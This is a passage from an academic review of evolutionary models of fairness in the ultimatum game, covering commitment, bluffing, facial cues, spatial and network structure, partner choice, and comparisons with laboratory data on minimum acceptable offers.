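Proposers always want to know the least a responder will accept, but responders want to reveal it only when doing so would raise the offer. The responder who insists on 0.4 wants the proposer to know this, because otherwise both get nothing. The responder who would accept 0.2 wants to hide it, because the proposer would use the information to keep another 0.1.

Akdeniz and van Veelen say that the responders who would rather hide their minimums are those with below-average ones. More precisely, they are those whose minimums are below the uninformed offer. In the simulations this offer is usually above the average minimum, so some responders with above-average minimums would also do better if proposers didn't know their minimums.

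Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that this partly shared interest makes some exchange of information likely even without a public record of past behaviour. The argument is strongest for responders whose demands exceed the usual offer, because both sides lose if the proposer doesn't recognise them.

### Bluffing

A responder could do even better by appearing to insist on 0.4 while being willing to accept 0.2. Such a bluffer would get 0.4 from proposers who notice the signs and 0.3 from those who don't. As bluffers spread, the signs become less reliable.

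Proposers can gain by meeting a demand even when most of the responders who make it are bluffing. Suppose that a fraction t of the responders who appear to insist on 0.4 really do, and the rest would accept 0.2. Offering 0.4 leaves the proposer 0.6 for certain. Offering 0.2 leaves them 0.8 with probability 1 − t, and nothing otherwise. Offering 0.4 is better on average as long as t is above one quarter, so up to three quarters of these responders could be bluffing. If more of them bluff, proposers do better to offer 0.2. The bluffers then get only 0.2, and the responders who really insist on 0.4 refuse and get nothing.

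*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes the likely result as an endless tug of war between proposers, committed responders and bluffers who fake commitment. On this view, a population in which all responders are committed won't last, because bluffers can invade it, but a population without any commitment won't last either. The latter depends on bluffers being imperfect copies of committed responders. If the two were indistinguishable, they would get the same offers, and committed responders would lose money by refusing the low ones.

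One reason to expect imperfect copies is that people can't fully control their faces. The psychologist Lawrence Reed makes this point in PsyPost's *angry faces back up verbal threats making them seem more credible*, adding that an expression can therefore make a spoken threat more credible. Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) tested this in *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*. Proposers in an ultimatum game read a responder's written threat while watching a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. When the responder demanded 70 per cent of the sum, proposers offered more if the face was angry. When the responder demanded half, which was credible anyway, the expression made no difference.

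However, as van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) point out in *Predictably Angry*, the faces belonged to actors who never had to accept or refuse anything. The experiment therefore supports one part of Frank's theory, that an angry look can bring better offers, but it also shows that someone who is only acting can get them.

Threats and promises can also affect bargaining. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* cites an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson in which one player could invest 60 kronor, which grew to 100. The other player proposed how to divide the 100, and the investor could refuse. When investors could threaten to reject low offers, offers rose and more investors chose to invest. Letting the other player make promises worked even better, and these players kept their promises. Frank had suggested that making a promise can trigger a commitment.

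Responders also try to look tougher when it can earn them better offers. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, responders demanded higher minimum offers when proposers could see what they had accepted or refused from others. But their minimums were above zero even when proposers couldn't see this, and Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that exaggerating one's toughness is worthwhile only if some people really are tough. Exaggerating in this way also costs more than putting on an angry face, because a responder has to turn down real money to build the record.

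Their broader reply is to set aside the problem of credibility and look at how people behave. People do refuse low offers, so evolution must have found some way to make them prefer refusing. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it can't show that commitment is the reason for refusals, since there are other models of the same behaviour.

### Can people tell who will refuse?

van Leeuwen and colleagues tested the theory's assumption that others can foresee a refusal. They photographed and filmed 131 students in Tilburg before telling them what game they would play. These students then acted as responders in a game over 9 euros, in which the proposer could offer either 5 or 2. All 62 who were offered 5 accepted. Of the 69 who were offered 2, 20 refused.

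In Amsterdam, 304 other people took part as observers. They saw pairs of responders who had been offered 2. In each pair, one responder had accepted and the other had refused, and the observers tried to pick out the refuser. They earned 5 euros for each correct answer in four randomly chosen trials. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

Some responders had also been filmed as they saw the low offer, and software rated the anger in their faces. The table shows how often observers were right for different kinds of pairs. The refusals in its last row come from a second game, in which responders stated in advance which offers they would accept.

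| Pairs | Photographs | Silent videos |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.8% | 51.7% |
| Refuser in the angriest quarter | 61.8% | 58.4% |
| Angry refuser, angry accepter | 58.5% | 53.4% |
| Refuser in the less angry half | 47.5% | 45.4% |
| Refusals stated in advance | 50.2% | 50.9% |

The overall result is well above chance for photographs but not distinguishable from chance for videos. The published version of *Predictably Angry* (2018) reports that observers who saw photographs did 10 per cent better than random guessing. In terms of the model, an accuracy of 54.8 per cent would be expected from people who knew the answer about one time in ten and otherwise guessed.

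The third row is directly relevant to bluffing, because it shows that observers could often distinguish angry refusers from people who seemed just as prone to anger but accepted the money. But the software captured the reactions of only 25 responders, and among these the difference in anger between refusers and accepters was not statistically significant. For the other 44, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated anger mainly from how asymmetric the face was. So the finding that observers were more accurate with angry refusers largely means that they were more accurate with refusers who had asymmetric faces.

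Asymmetry was a surprisingly good clue, since an observer who always chose the less symmetrical face would have been right 69 per cent of the time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that asymmetry reflects disturbances in a person's development that also make impulses harder to control, though they regard the biology as unsettled. Nobody can make their face asymmetric at will, so people couldn't deliberately fake this cue. Evolution could still make it unreliable, because a person with an asymmetric face and a calm temper would get the better offers without the costly refusals. The cue would stay reliable only if the same cause produced both the asymmetry and the tendency to refuse, and selection couldn't easily separate them.

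The last row is awkward for the model. The trait that evolves there is a fixed minimum acceptable offer, which is more like the minimums people state in advance than a burst of anger, yet observers couldn't tell who had stated a high minimum. Similarly, in a study by Jaschke and colleagues that van Leeuwen and colleagues describe, proposers who saw photographs gave more to trustworthy-looking responders, but looking trustworthy was unrelated to the minimums that responders stated.

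It is also unclear whether such weak cues are worth acting on. In the Tilburg game, 29 per cent of responders refused the low offer. If a proposer could judge single faces with 54.8 per cent accuracy, a responder who looked like a refuser would have about a 33 per cent chance of being one. The low offer would still earn the proposer 4.7 euros on average, compared with 4 from the high offer, so a proposer who wanted only money would ignore the face. With a finer range of offers, though, the slightly higher risk of refusal could justify a slightly higher offer. That would be enough for the model, because small average gains for demanding responders can add up over many generations.

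van Leeuwen and colleagues add that one should expect detection to be imperfect wherever both types exist, because refusers would die out if nobody could detect them and accepters would decline if everybody could.

### Why offers might stop at half

With full observability, responders in the model take most of the sum, which real responders don't. Even partial observability gives no special status to an equal split. Suppose that s is 0.6, uninformed proposers offer half, and informed ones will match a demand of 0.9. A responder who insists on 0.9 earns 0.54 on average, more than the 0.5 earned by one who insists on half. (Small mutations would have trouble reaching such a demand, because minimums just above half earn less than half does.)

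Akdeniz and van Veelen think offers above half would not evolve in practice, because proposers could also commit themselves, by refusing to match high demands. In the model this never helps proposers, because responders can't see a proposer's limit and adjust to it. If responders could, a proposer with a limit of 0.5 would lead a responder who might have demanded 0.8 to ask for 0.5 instead, and would keep 0.5 rather than 0.2. Fully visible limits would return the advantage to proposers.

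Akdeniz and van Veelen expect the nature of the game to make commitment easier for proposers than for responders. This seems reasonable, because an offer binds the proposer as soon as they make it, whereas a responder must convince the proposer beforehand that they will reject a low offer, even though they will not want to when the time comes. If so, responders should rarely get more than half. This is a plausible reason for an upper limit of half, but it doesn't explain why so many offers are exactly half. Akdeniz and van Veelen did not add a second layer of observability to the simulations, because they doubted it would be useful. The results would depend on how visible the modeller made each side's limit.

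### Observability that doesn't evolve

The limitation that Akdeniz and van Veelen stress most is that s is fixed. Proposers and responders have conflicting interests over information, which suggests that s should evolve. Selection would favour proposers who are better at reading faces, as well as demanding responders who show their temper and lenient responders who conceal how little they would accept. There is no reason to expect these pressures to balance at s = 0.3 or any other particular value.

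Observability would also stop being the same for everyone. In the model, proposers recognise a responder who would accept 0.2 just as often as one who insists on 0.4, so failing to recognise a responder reveals nothing about them. But suppose all responders who insist on 0.4 learn to make this obvious, while those who would accept 0.2 stay hidden. A proposer who sees no sign of insistence can then infer that the responder would accept 0.2, and has no reason to offer 0.3. Lenient responders would lose the higher offers they get in the model when proposers don't recognise them, and would have a stronger incentive to bluff.

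## Neighbours and chosen partners

Most of the models so far pair players at random from the whole population. In a large population, a refusal then does little harm to the refuser's competitors, and the refuser cannot look for another offer. Real bargainers often deal with and copy the same few neighbours, and they can often look for a better offer after turning down a bad one. Adding either feature to the models makes refusals more profitable, but for different reasons.

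### How fair clusters grow

In *The spatial ultimatum game*, Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000) compared a population that mixes freely with one arranged in space. In the spatial version, players bargain only with their neighbours, taking both roles with each, and then compete with them to place offspring on each site, with chances proportional to their payoffs. Offers fell to very low levels when players mixed freely, but much fairer outcomes evolved in the spatial version.

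The simplest arrangement is a ring on which everyone has two neighbours. Suppose one stretch of the ring holds low players, who offer very little and accept anything, and the next holds fair players, who offer 0.4 of the sum and refuse anything less. Two players of the same type earn 1 each when they meet. At the border, the fair player refuses the low offer, while the low player accepts 0.4 and leaves the fair player 0.6. The fair player at the border therefore earns 1.6 in total, and the low player beside it 1.4.

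Three players compete for each site at the border, and their payoffs add up to 5. The fair player has a 32 per cent chance of taking the low player's site, while the low player has a 28 per cent chance of taking the fair player's. For a fair offer of p, the border tends to move in favour of the fair players when

2 − p > 1 + p, or p < 1/2.

Refusing helps by reducing a rival's payoff, as in the pairwise contests of Rand and colleagues. Fair newcomers in those contests did badly at first because they met almost nobody like themselves, but fair players in a cluster meet each other from the start.

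Small clusters of fair players face stricter limits on what they can offer and still spread. According to Wedgwood (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game*, Page and colleagues found that two fair players side by side on a ring are likely to spread if they offer no more than 43 per cent. On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, they found that a block of nine is likely to spread only if its members offer no more than 34.2 per cent, because each player at a corner of the block has two neighbours who make low offers. Offers in the original simulations evolved to about 34 per cent, according to Iranzo, Román and Sánchez (2011), in *The spatial Ultimatum game revisited*.

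Wedgwood repeated these simulations with several arrangements of players. The grid in the table had 10,000 players and the other populations had 100.

| Arrangement | Neighbours each | Average offer | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Ring | 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Ring | 8 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Square grid | 4 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random network | 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Random network | 8 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

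(Wedgwood suspected that offers on the wider rings were still rising when the simulations stopped.)

Having few partners isn't enough to produce fair offers. When each player had four neighbours, players on a grid offered a third of the sum, while those on a random network offered a tenth, about the same as in a freely mixing population. On a grid, players close together share some neighbours, so fair players can form clusters. On a random network, a player usually has no link to a neighbour's other neighbours, which leaves fair players more exposed to players who make low offers.

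### Whom players copy

Offers on a grid also depend heavily on how players choose whom to copy. Iranzo and colleagues tried two rules on a grid of 1,600 players with four neighbours each. Under one rule, players copy their most successful neighbour. Under the other, they pick a neighbour at random and, if it earned more than they did, copy it with a probability that grows with the difference. Copies were either exact or off by up to 0.001. The table gives the results when everyone took each role once with each neighbour.

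| Whom players copy | Copies | Average offer | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neighbour | exact | 0.184 | 0.183 |
| Best neighbour | slightly inexact | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Random neighbour who earned more | exact | 0.404 | 0.366 |
| Random neighbour who earned more | slightly inexact | 0.401 | 0.383 |

When players copied their best neighbour exactly, patches with different strategies survived side by side, and none could invade the others. Tiny copying errors removed this stability and brought offers down almost to zero. The errors give players slightly different offers and minimums, so many offers fall just short of the responder's minimum. A player with a slightly lower minimum accepts more of these offers and becomes the most successful in the neighbourhood, so its neighbours soon copy it. Slightly lower offers then earn more, and the process repeats.

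The decline happens in many small steps, each with only a weak advantage, so chance can interrupt it. When players looked at a random neighbour, offers stayed near 0.4. Even when they copied their best neighbour, with errors, assigning the roles at random kept offers at about 0.34.

Some of the fair outcomes are therefore weaker evidence that selection produces fairness. The populations started with strategies spread over the whole range, so they included many responders who refused low offers. Players with very low offers and minimums disappeared within the first few rounds, and Iranzo and colleagues attribute the high offers that remained to a lack of further evolution. The evidence for selection is stronger under the copying rule of Page and colleagues. In Wedgwood's runs with that rule, offers on the grid fell at first and then rose as fair clusters spread.

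In nearly all these simulations, minimums were only slightly below offers, whereas real responders accept much less than proposers usually give. The gap was wider in a population of 100, where copying a random neighbour with small errors led to average offers of 0.31 and minimums of 0.22.

The outcome also depends on the number of possible strategies. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012), in *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness*, divided the ranges of offers and minimums into equal intervals. With three or five intervals, two strategies survived, both with minimums in the lowest interval and offers in the lowest two. With more intervals, a single strategy took over, usually offering about 0.32 with 11 intervals, 0.45 with 41 and 0.48 with 161. A game with only a few possible offers can therefore be a poor guide to results on a grid, although it was a good guide for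 freely mixing populations.

### Links that last one round

Players on a grid always have the same neighbours, but people change partners. Wang, Fu and Wang (2024), in *Deterministic theory of evolutionary games on temporal networks*, studied a very large population in which players form new random links each round. After playing with everyone they are linked to, players compare their payoff with that of one of these partners, and are slightly more likely to copy a partner who earned more.

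If selection is weak, the replicator equation still describes this population after a change to the payoffs. Let a(i, j) be what strategy i earns against strategy j. The adjusted payoff is

a(i, j) + w[a(i, j) − a(j, i)].

The second term rewards a player for earning more than the partner, because either may also copy the other. The weight w is larger when players have fewer partners per round. In one setting that Wang and colleagues use to check their equations, players have about eight partners each and w is about 0.13. With half as many partners, w would be 0.3.

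We can apply this to the two-offer game, with a high offer of 0.4 and a low offer of 0.1. Against a low player, a lenient player earns 0.7 and a fair player, who refuses the low offer, earns 0.6. In a freely mixing population, this difference of 0.1 gradually removes refusals. But the fair player earns 0.2 more than the low partner, while the lenient player earns 0.6 less. The adjusted payoffs are 0.6 + 0.2w for the fair player and 0.7 − 0.6w for the lenient one, so the fair player does better when w is above 1/8. For any low offer l, refusing it pays when

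w > l/(1 − 2l).

Refusing an offer of a tenth of the sum benefits a player only with eight or fewer partners per round. Under that condition, occasional low offers increase the share of players who refuse them rather than reducing it.

Wang and colleagues report that fairness emerges in the two-offer game on such networks. Even with this change, drift can still replace fair players with lenient ones. Low players also benefit from the second term when they meet lenient players. When w is 0.13, about 38 per cent of a high-offering population must refuse low offers to keep low players out, compared with a third under free mixing.

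The copying rule is essential here too. If players compared themselves with random strangers instead of people they had just played, w would be zero and the game would reduce to the original one.

### When the other side is another species

Reducing a partner's payoff gives no such advantage if proposers and responders never compete with each other. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) gives an example from nature. *Epicephala* moths pollinate *Glochidion* trees and lay eggs on the flowers, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. The seeds they leave are the moth's offer to the tree. The tree can refuse by dropping a flower that holds too many eggs, and then neither side gains from it.

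In the model, each site of a 25 by 25 grid holds one proposer and one responder, who play with each other. Both species then reproduce, and each new individual descends from a parent at the same site or one of the four next to it. For comparison, Suzuki and colleagues also shuffled the proposers at random before each game.

When selection was weak, average offers and minimums were close to one half with or without shuffling. Stronger selection lowered offers, but they stayed higher with local play than with shuffling. Under strong selection, average offers and minimums were near 0.05 most of the time. With local play, they occasionally rose together, sometimes almost to one half, before falling back.

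Offers begin to rise when a generous proposer and a demanding responder happen to share a site. Suppose the selection strength is 10, everyone else offers 0.05, and the new pair agree on 0.4. The responder earns 0.35 more than its neighbours, which makes it about 33 times as likely as each of them to be chosen as a parent. Its offspring spread to nearby sites, where they refuse the low offers of the proposers there. Those proposers then earn nothing, and the generous proposer's offspring can replace them.

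Demanding responders gain because their relatives tend to meet generous proposers, not because a refusal harms a competitor. They lose this advantage once high offers have spread everywhere. A responder with a lower minimum then does just as well, so refusals become rarer and low offers return. The process depends on some chance in reproduction, because a generous proposer initially earns less than its neighbours and would disappear at once if only the best neighbour could reproduce. New strategies also come from the whole range, so the objection about mutation bias in the results of Rand and colleagues also applies to the high averages under weak selection here.

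### Neighbours who claim at the same time

The equal split is easier to sustain in the demand game, where it is stable once everyone uses it. But a freely mixing population could get stuck with a mixture of modest and greedy claims. In *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), Jason McKenzie Alexander and Brian Skyrms placed the players on a grid, gave each eight neighbours and let them copy the most successful one. Almost every run ended with everyone claiming half.

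The payoffs at a straight border show why. On one side are fair players, who claim 5 out of 10, and on the other some players claim 4 and others 6. A fair player whose eight neighbours are all fair earns 5 from each, or 40 in total. Players just across the border have three fair neighbours. Those who claim 4 always get it, and earn 32. Those who claim 6 get nothing from the fair neighbours and at most 30 from the other five. A fair player at the border therefore has a fair neighbour behind who earns more than any neighbour across the border, and has no reason to switch.

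The fair region can also expand. Where it borders players who all claim 4, the fair players at the border earn 40 and their neighbours 32, so the neighbours switch to claiming 5. Where it borders players who all claim 6, the fair players earn 25 and their neighbours nothing. A mixed region can resist for a time, because a greedy player surrounded by modest ones earns 48. But others then copy the greedy player, and greedy players earn nothing when they meet each other.

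This argument relies on imitation. If each player instead made the best reply to what all eight neighbours last claimed, a fair player at the border with three greedy neighbours would earn 25 by claiming 5 again and 32 by claiming 4. That player would switch to 4, and the fair region could shrink. Players who imitate their neighbours meet their own kind more often, which also helped fairness in the earlier models of correlation. They also learn from successful players behind the border, whose results a best reply would ignore.

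### The value of the next bargain

Players on a grid cannot choose their partners. If responders can instead leave and look for someone else, refusing an offer can benefit them even when it harms no rival and earns them no reputation.

Suppose everyone offers 2 out of 10 and accepts any offer, and each player in a new pair is equally likely to propose. A responder who is offered 2 can refuse and find another partner. The next bargain is worth 5 on average, because the player will either propose and keep 8 or respond and get 2. Refusing is better than accepting as long as the search costs less than 3.

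The value of 5 doesn't depend on what people currently offer. If everyone offers x and everyone accepts, the next bargain is worth

½(10 − x) + ½x = 5.

Suppose the delay reduces the value of the next bargain by a tenth. Responders should refuse anything below 4.5, and a proposer has no reason to offer more, so offers settle at 4.5. If the delay halves the value, they settle at 2.5. In general, if a fraction δ of the value remains after the search, the lowest acceptable share is δ/2, which approaches one half as the loss from delay shrinks.

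The result depends on players changing roles. If responders always remain responders, the next bargain is worth only what the next proposer will offer. Suppose everyone offers 3 and a delay reduces an offer's value by a tenth. Responders will then accept 2.7, so proposers offer 2.7. Refusing is then worth only 2.43, so offers fall again and continue falling towards zero.

In Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard's 2011 model, the equal split evolves when roles are random and players can choose their partners. Even the first responder to refuse a low offer gains by it, whereas in many earlier models, such as the two-offer game, a fair player did badly until enough others refused low offers.

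In these models, a refusal must lead to another opportunity if it is to favour fairness. Wedgwood simulated a population in which each meeting had a cost and players who failed to agree could blacklist each other. Blacklisting saved both players the cost of another useless meeting, so it gave the fairer player no advantage over the other, and fair offers evolved only when the costs were unrealistically high. In Ichinose and Sayama's *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), a refusal can lead to another offer from the same proposer, and both players' choices vary at random around their usual values. The minimum offers that players would accept rose substantially only when the chance of another round after a refusal was about 80 per cent or higher. Without the random variation, another round made no difference, because the proposer would repeat the same offer.

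Kitcher's weak animal gained by accepting poor offers because stronger partners then chose it more often. This works when partners are scarce, but a responder that can easily fill all its time with bargains worth 5 gains nothing from being chosen more often for bargains worth 1.

### Strong and weak partners

In nature, the power to dictate terms is seldom assigned at random. A stronger animal may have it every time it meets a weaker one. Debove, Baumard and André, in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (2015), asked whether equal division survives this imbalance. In the most unequal version of their model, strong players always propose to weak ones, while two players of equal strength are equally likely to propose. Strength isn't inherited, so each generation contains both strong and weak players.

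A weak player can still do well by waiting for another weak player. Suppose that half the population is weak and that strong players offer weak ones y out of 10. A bargain between two weak players is worth 5 to each on average, so a weak player's next bargain is worth ½ × 5 + ½y. If a fraction δ of this remains after the search, the lowest acceptable offer is

y = 2.5δ/(1 − 0.5δ).

When a delay reduces the payoff by a tenth, this gives an offer of 4.1, slightly below the 4.5 that players of equal strength would offer each other. When the delay halves the payoff, the offer falls to 1.7. As the reduction approaches zero, the offer approaches 5, even though weak players can never propose to strong ones.

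Debove and colleagues replaced this fixed cost with the time it takes to find a partner. Their simulations began with strong players offering nothing to weak ones. Offers rose to nearly half when a partnership lasted about a hundred times as long as the search for a new partner, but stayed very low when the search took a hundred times as long as the partnership. When searches were relatively short, offers were still close to half in populations of only 50 and in populations where just 5 per cent of players were weak.

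That last result holds only if players lose very little by searching. If only one player in twenty is weak, a weak player has to wait a long time for another weak one. The same calculation then gives an offer of 4.2 if a player loses 1 per cent with each delay, but only 1.6 if the loss is 10 per cent.

Partners can also differ in how much they produce. In *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017), some players produce 2 units of a resource in a given time and others produce 1. Two high producers make 4 units together and can expect 2 each, so a high producer won't accept less than 2 from a low producer. A high and a low producer make 3 units together, which leaves 1 for the low producer. In the simulations, high producers in these mixed pairs received 66 per cent of the total and low producers 33 per cent, while pairs of equal producers split the total equally.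 When partners were hard to find, whoever decided the division kept most of the resource, whatever each had contributed.

The same mechanism therefore produces equal shares between a strong and a weak player, but unequal shares between a high and a low producer. In the first model, strength only determines who proposes, and gives the strong player nothing extra to divide. Productivity increases what a player can earn with other partners, so a more productive player gets a larger share.

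### Competition on both sides

*Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) concludes that choosing partners leads to equal division only when both sides have equally good outside options, meaning what each person could get elsewhere. Its behavioural experiment, simulations and mathematical model all supported this conclusion. The paper starts from other experiments, in which people who competed to be chosen as partners became either too generous or too selfish for an equal division.

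*Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2024) shows how offers depend on the numbers of proposers and responders. Every proposer has a sum of 1 to divide and announces an offer. Each responder then chooses a proposer without knowing the other responders' choices. If several choose the same proposer, one of them is picked at random to receive the offer and the rest get nothing. A proposer whom nobody chooses also gets nothing.

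With one proposer and several responders, the subgame-perfect offer is zero, as in the ordinary game. With one responder and several proposers, competition raises the offer to the whole sum. With two of each, both proposers offer half and the responders choose between them at random.

When both proposers offer half, neither gains by changing the offer. Each has a 75 per cent chance of attracting at least one of the two responders, and so earns 0.375 on average. If one proposer cuts the offer to 0.4, each responder still chooses it one time in three, because two responders at the same proposer have to compete for one offer. That proposer then has a 56 per cent chance of attracting someone and earns 0.333. Raising the offer to 0.6 increases this chance to 87 per cent, but the proposer keeps only 0.4 and earns 0.347.

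In a very large market, what matters is the number of responders per proposer, r. Responders spread themselves so that every offer is equally worthwhile, and the best offer for proposers is

r/(eʳ − 1),

where e is about 2.718. A responder then earns e⁻ʳ on average, which is less than the offer because some responders go away with nothing.

| Responders per proposer | Offer | Responder's average payoff | Proposer's average payoff |
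|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 1.15 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Offers in this market depend on its size and the ratio of responders to proposers, and do not naturally settle at half. With equal numbers on both sides, offers are exactly half when each side has two people, but 58 per cent in a large market. Doubling the number of responders in the large market cuts offers to 31 per cent. Krakovská and colleagues suggest two possible thresholds for what a responder might consider fair, 36.8 and 31.8 per cent of the sum. These are a responder's average payoffs when the two sides are equal in number and when they earn the same on average, respectively. Many real responders begin to refuse offers near these levels, but treating an average payoff in a market as the minimum acceptable offer in a two-person game is conjecture.

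### Nobody else to turn to

The main objection to explaining refusals by partner choice is that laboratory responders cannot choose their partners. If they refuse, they get no other partner and earn nothing, so they should accept any positive offer. Debove and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not strictly an ultimatum game because it includes partner choice.

The usual reply is that people bring into the laboratory a disposition that developed where other partners were available. This is plausible, but people also adjust to the alternatives they can see. In experiments cited by Krakovská and colleagues, competition between proposers raised offers and competition between responders lowered them. Anyone who gives the usual reply must therefore explain why people adjust to rivals in the room but not to the lack of any other partner. Perhaps people can judge what a share is worth when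 they see rivals, but have no such information in an anonymous pairing and fall back on their usual standard. If so, people from places where partners are hard to find should accept lower offers in the laboratory than people who can easily find someone else.

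## The models compared and tested against laboratory play

Reputation, partner choice, noisy learning and weak selection can all raise average offers well above zero, and several of these models match laboratory averages under suitable settings. Averages are therefore of little help in choosing between the models. The models differ more in how they explain why refusals survive, so they predict different numbers of people holding each minimum acceptable offer.

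### What keeps refusals in the population

The review by Debove, Baumard and André, *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game*, finds no consensus among modellers, and perhaps not even a debate. It sorts 36 models into six families, including a reputation family that contains the model of Nowak and colleagues. A later paper, *Effects of empathy on the evolution of fairness in group-structured populations* (2019), lists seven proposed factors: reputation, empathy, alternating roles, randomness, spite, the size of the stakes and spatial structure.

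Such groupings depend on which ingredient one considers essential. Akdeniz and van Veelen prefer to class the reputation model under commitment, because they think reputation only supplies the information that makes a commitment to refuse worthwhile. Whether refusing ever benefits the refuser matters more for testing the models, so the table groups them that way, starting with those in which refusing brings little or no benefit.

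| Model | What keeps refusals going | Does refusing ever pay? | What players know | Minimum acceptable offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Low offers vanish before refusers do | No | Nothing about their partner | Depend on the starting population |
| Gale and colleagues | Errors replace the refusers that selection removes | No | Nothing about their partner | Lower ones at least as common as higher ones |
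| Rand and colleagues | Weak selection and mutation | Barely, by lowering a rival's payoff | Nothing about their partner | Lower ones more common, averaged over time |
| Huck and Oechssler | Refusing hurts rivals more than the refuser | Yes, in small groups | Proposers know the mix of types in the group | Two types of responder, which can coexist |
| Page and colleagues | Clusters of fair players outcompete their neighbours | Yes, relative to neighbours | Nothing about their partner | Just below offers |
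| Nowak and colleagues | Refusers get better offers later | Yes | Proposers hear of some past acceptances | Slightly below offers, rising with information |
| Akdeniz and van Veelen | Proposers match the demands they recognise | Yes | Proposers sometimes know the responder's minimum | Average rises with observability |
| Debove and colleagues | Refusing frees a player to find a better partner | Yes, if searching is cheap | Responders know what a partner would give | Close to offers |
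| Ellingsen (demand game) | Opponents who can adjust give way | Yes | Players recognise each other's strategies | Most players insist on half |

Refusing an offer can benefit a player in two ways. In models with reputation or partner choice, the refuser ends up with more than an undemanding player would. In models with small groups or a grid, the refuser loses money but improves its position relative to competitors who lose more.

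### Why higher demands should be rarer

If responders never gain by refusing, selection either favours a lower minimum over a higher one or is neutral between them. Errors and mutations can keep high minimums in the population, but they should still be rarer than low ones.

The equations of Gale and colleagues show how this works. When the population has stopped changing, noise must bring in responders with a minimum of j as fast as selection and noise remove them. Their share of the population is then

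yⱼ = δψⱼ/[δ + (1 − δ)(ρ̄ − ρⱼ)],

where δ is the responders' noise level, ψⱼ the share of errors that lead to that minimum, and ρ̄ − ρⱼ the amount by which its payoff falls short of the average. A higher minimum never earns more, so its shortfall is never smaller. If errors lead to all minimums equally often, yⱼ can't rise as j rises.

The average minimum doesn't show this pattern. Suppose minimums are most frequent at zero and their frequency falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the whole sum. The average minimum is then a third of the sum, which is more than the 27.1 per cent that Schank and Miller found in experiments. A noisy model could therefore match the laboratory average and still have the wrong distribution.

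Rand and colleagues' result that the most common strategy offers a third and demands a third is only an apparent exception, because it concerns pairs of an offer and a minimum rather than minimums alone. Under very weak selection, the total frequency of players with a minimum of q, whatever they offer, exceeds that of players with a minimum of 1 by an amount proportional to 1 − q², so the lower the minimum, the more common it is. Players with high minimums more often offer less than they would accept, and so fail to agree with others of their own type.

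When Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt the model of Gale and colleagues with local mutation, the distribution of minimums had a spike at the lowest value followed by a dip, because mutants could not move below the bottom of the range. This small irregularity near zero doesn't affect a comparison between broad ranges of minimums.

### The pooled data

To test the prediction, Akdeniz and van Veelen combined eight experiments that used the strategy method, in which responders state what they would accept before they learn the offer. The data set in the paper's 2022 draft contains 2,545 responders. More of them had a minimum acceptable offer above 25 and up to 50 per cent of the sum than had one below 25 per cent, and zero was far from the most common minimum.

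The choice of ranges doesn't seem to produce this result. With a sum of 10 divided in whole units, the lower range (0, 1 and 2) and the upper range (3, 4 and 5) each contain three options. Broad ranges also reduce the influence of round numbers, which subjects tend to prefer. Pooling different populations could not have reversed the pattern either, because the sum of declining distributions also declines.

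About half the responders come from three experiments that asked for a separate answer to each possible offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen left out people whose answers didn't follow a recognisable threshold. They kept those who refused very low offers, accepted intermediate ones and then refused offers well above half. For these people, they used the lowest accepted offer as the minimum. Most of the models in this literature don't allow for such refusals of generous offers. Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, added these refusals to an evolutionary model and found that they helped fairness overcome selfishness.

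The published version (2023) concludes that the observed distributions conflict with the models of Gale and colleagues and Rand and colleagues, and with any other model in which refusing brings no benefit. The claim about other models needs qualifying. In Skyrms's run that ended with Fairman and Easy Rider, refusing never brought a benefit, but Fairman, the more demanding type, remained more common because it started with four times as many players.

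That outcome disappears with trembles, and mutation or drift can also undo it. The test therefore excludes populations that selection and unbiased mutation have brought into balance, but not a population still shaped by its starting point. One would then have to explain how so many people came to refuse in the first place.

Biased errors could also produce a peak in responders' minimums. Suppose nearly everyone offers 9 out of 40, and errors lead responders to a minimum of 8 twice as often as to a minimum of 2. Responders with either minimum earn almost the same, so those who hold 8 will be almost twice as common as those who hold 2. But the modeller would have created that peak by choosing the errors. Akdeniz and van Veelen raise the same objection to mutation bias, and it applies unless independent evidence shows that people make such errors.

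### Selfish people who make mistakes

Perhaps laboratory responders care only about money and sometimes make mistakes. In 1995, the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, a way to model such mistakes. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, and the more money a mistake would lose them, the less often they make it. Each player also takes the others' mistakes into account.

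In the standard version for the ultimatum game, a responder who is offered a share x accepts it with probability

1/[1 + exp(−λx)],

where λ measures how strongly the player responds to differences in payoff. When λ is 8, for example, responders accept an offer of 10 per cent about 69 per cent of the time and an offer of 30 per cent about 92 per cent of the time. If the offer is zero, accepting and refusing pay the same, so responders do each half the time whatever the value of λ. They should accept every positive offer more often than they refuse it.

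Akdeniz and van Veelen tested this on 1,496 responses from experiments in which responders reacted to an actual offer. They fitted one curve with the acceptance rate fixed at 50 per cent for an offer of zero, and another without that constraint. The table gives the acceptance rates implied by their estimates.

| Offer | Selfish responders with mistakes | Unrestricted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 26% |
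| 10% | 62% | 43% |
| 20% | 72% | 61% |
| 30% | 81% | 77% |
| 40% | 87% | 88% |
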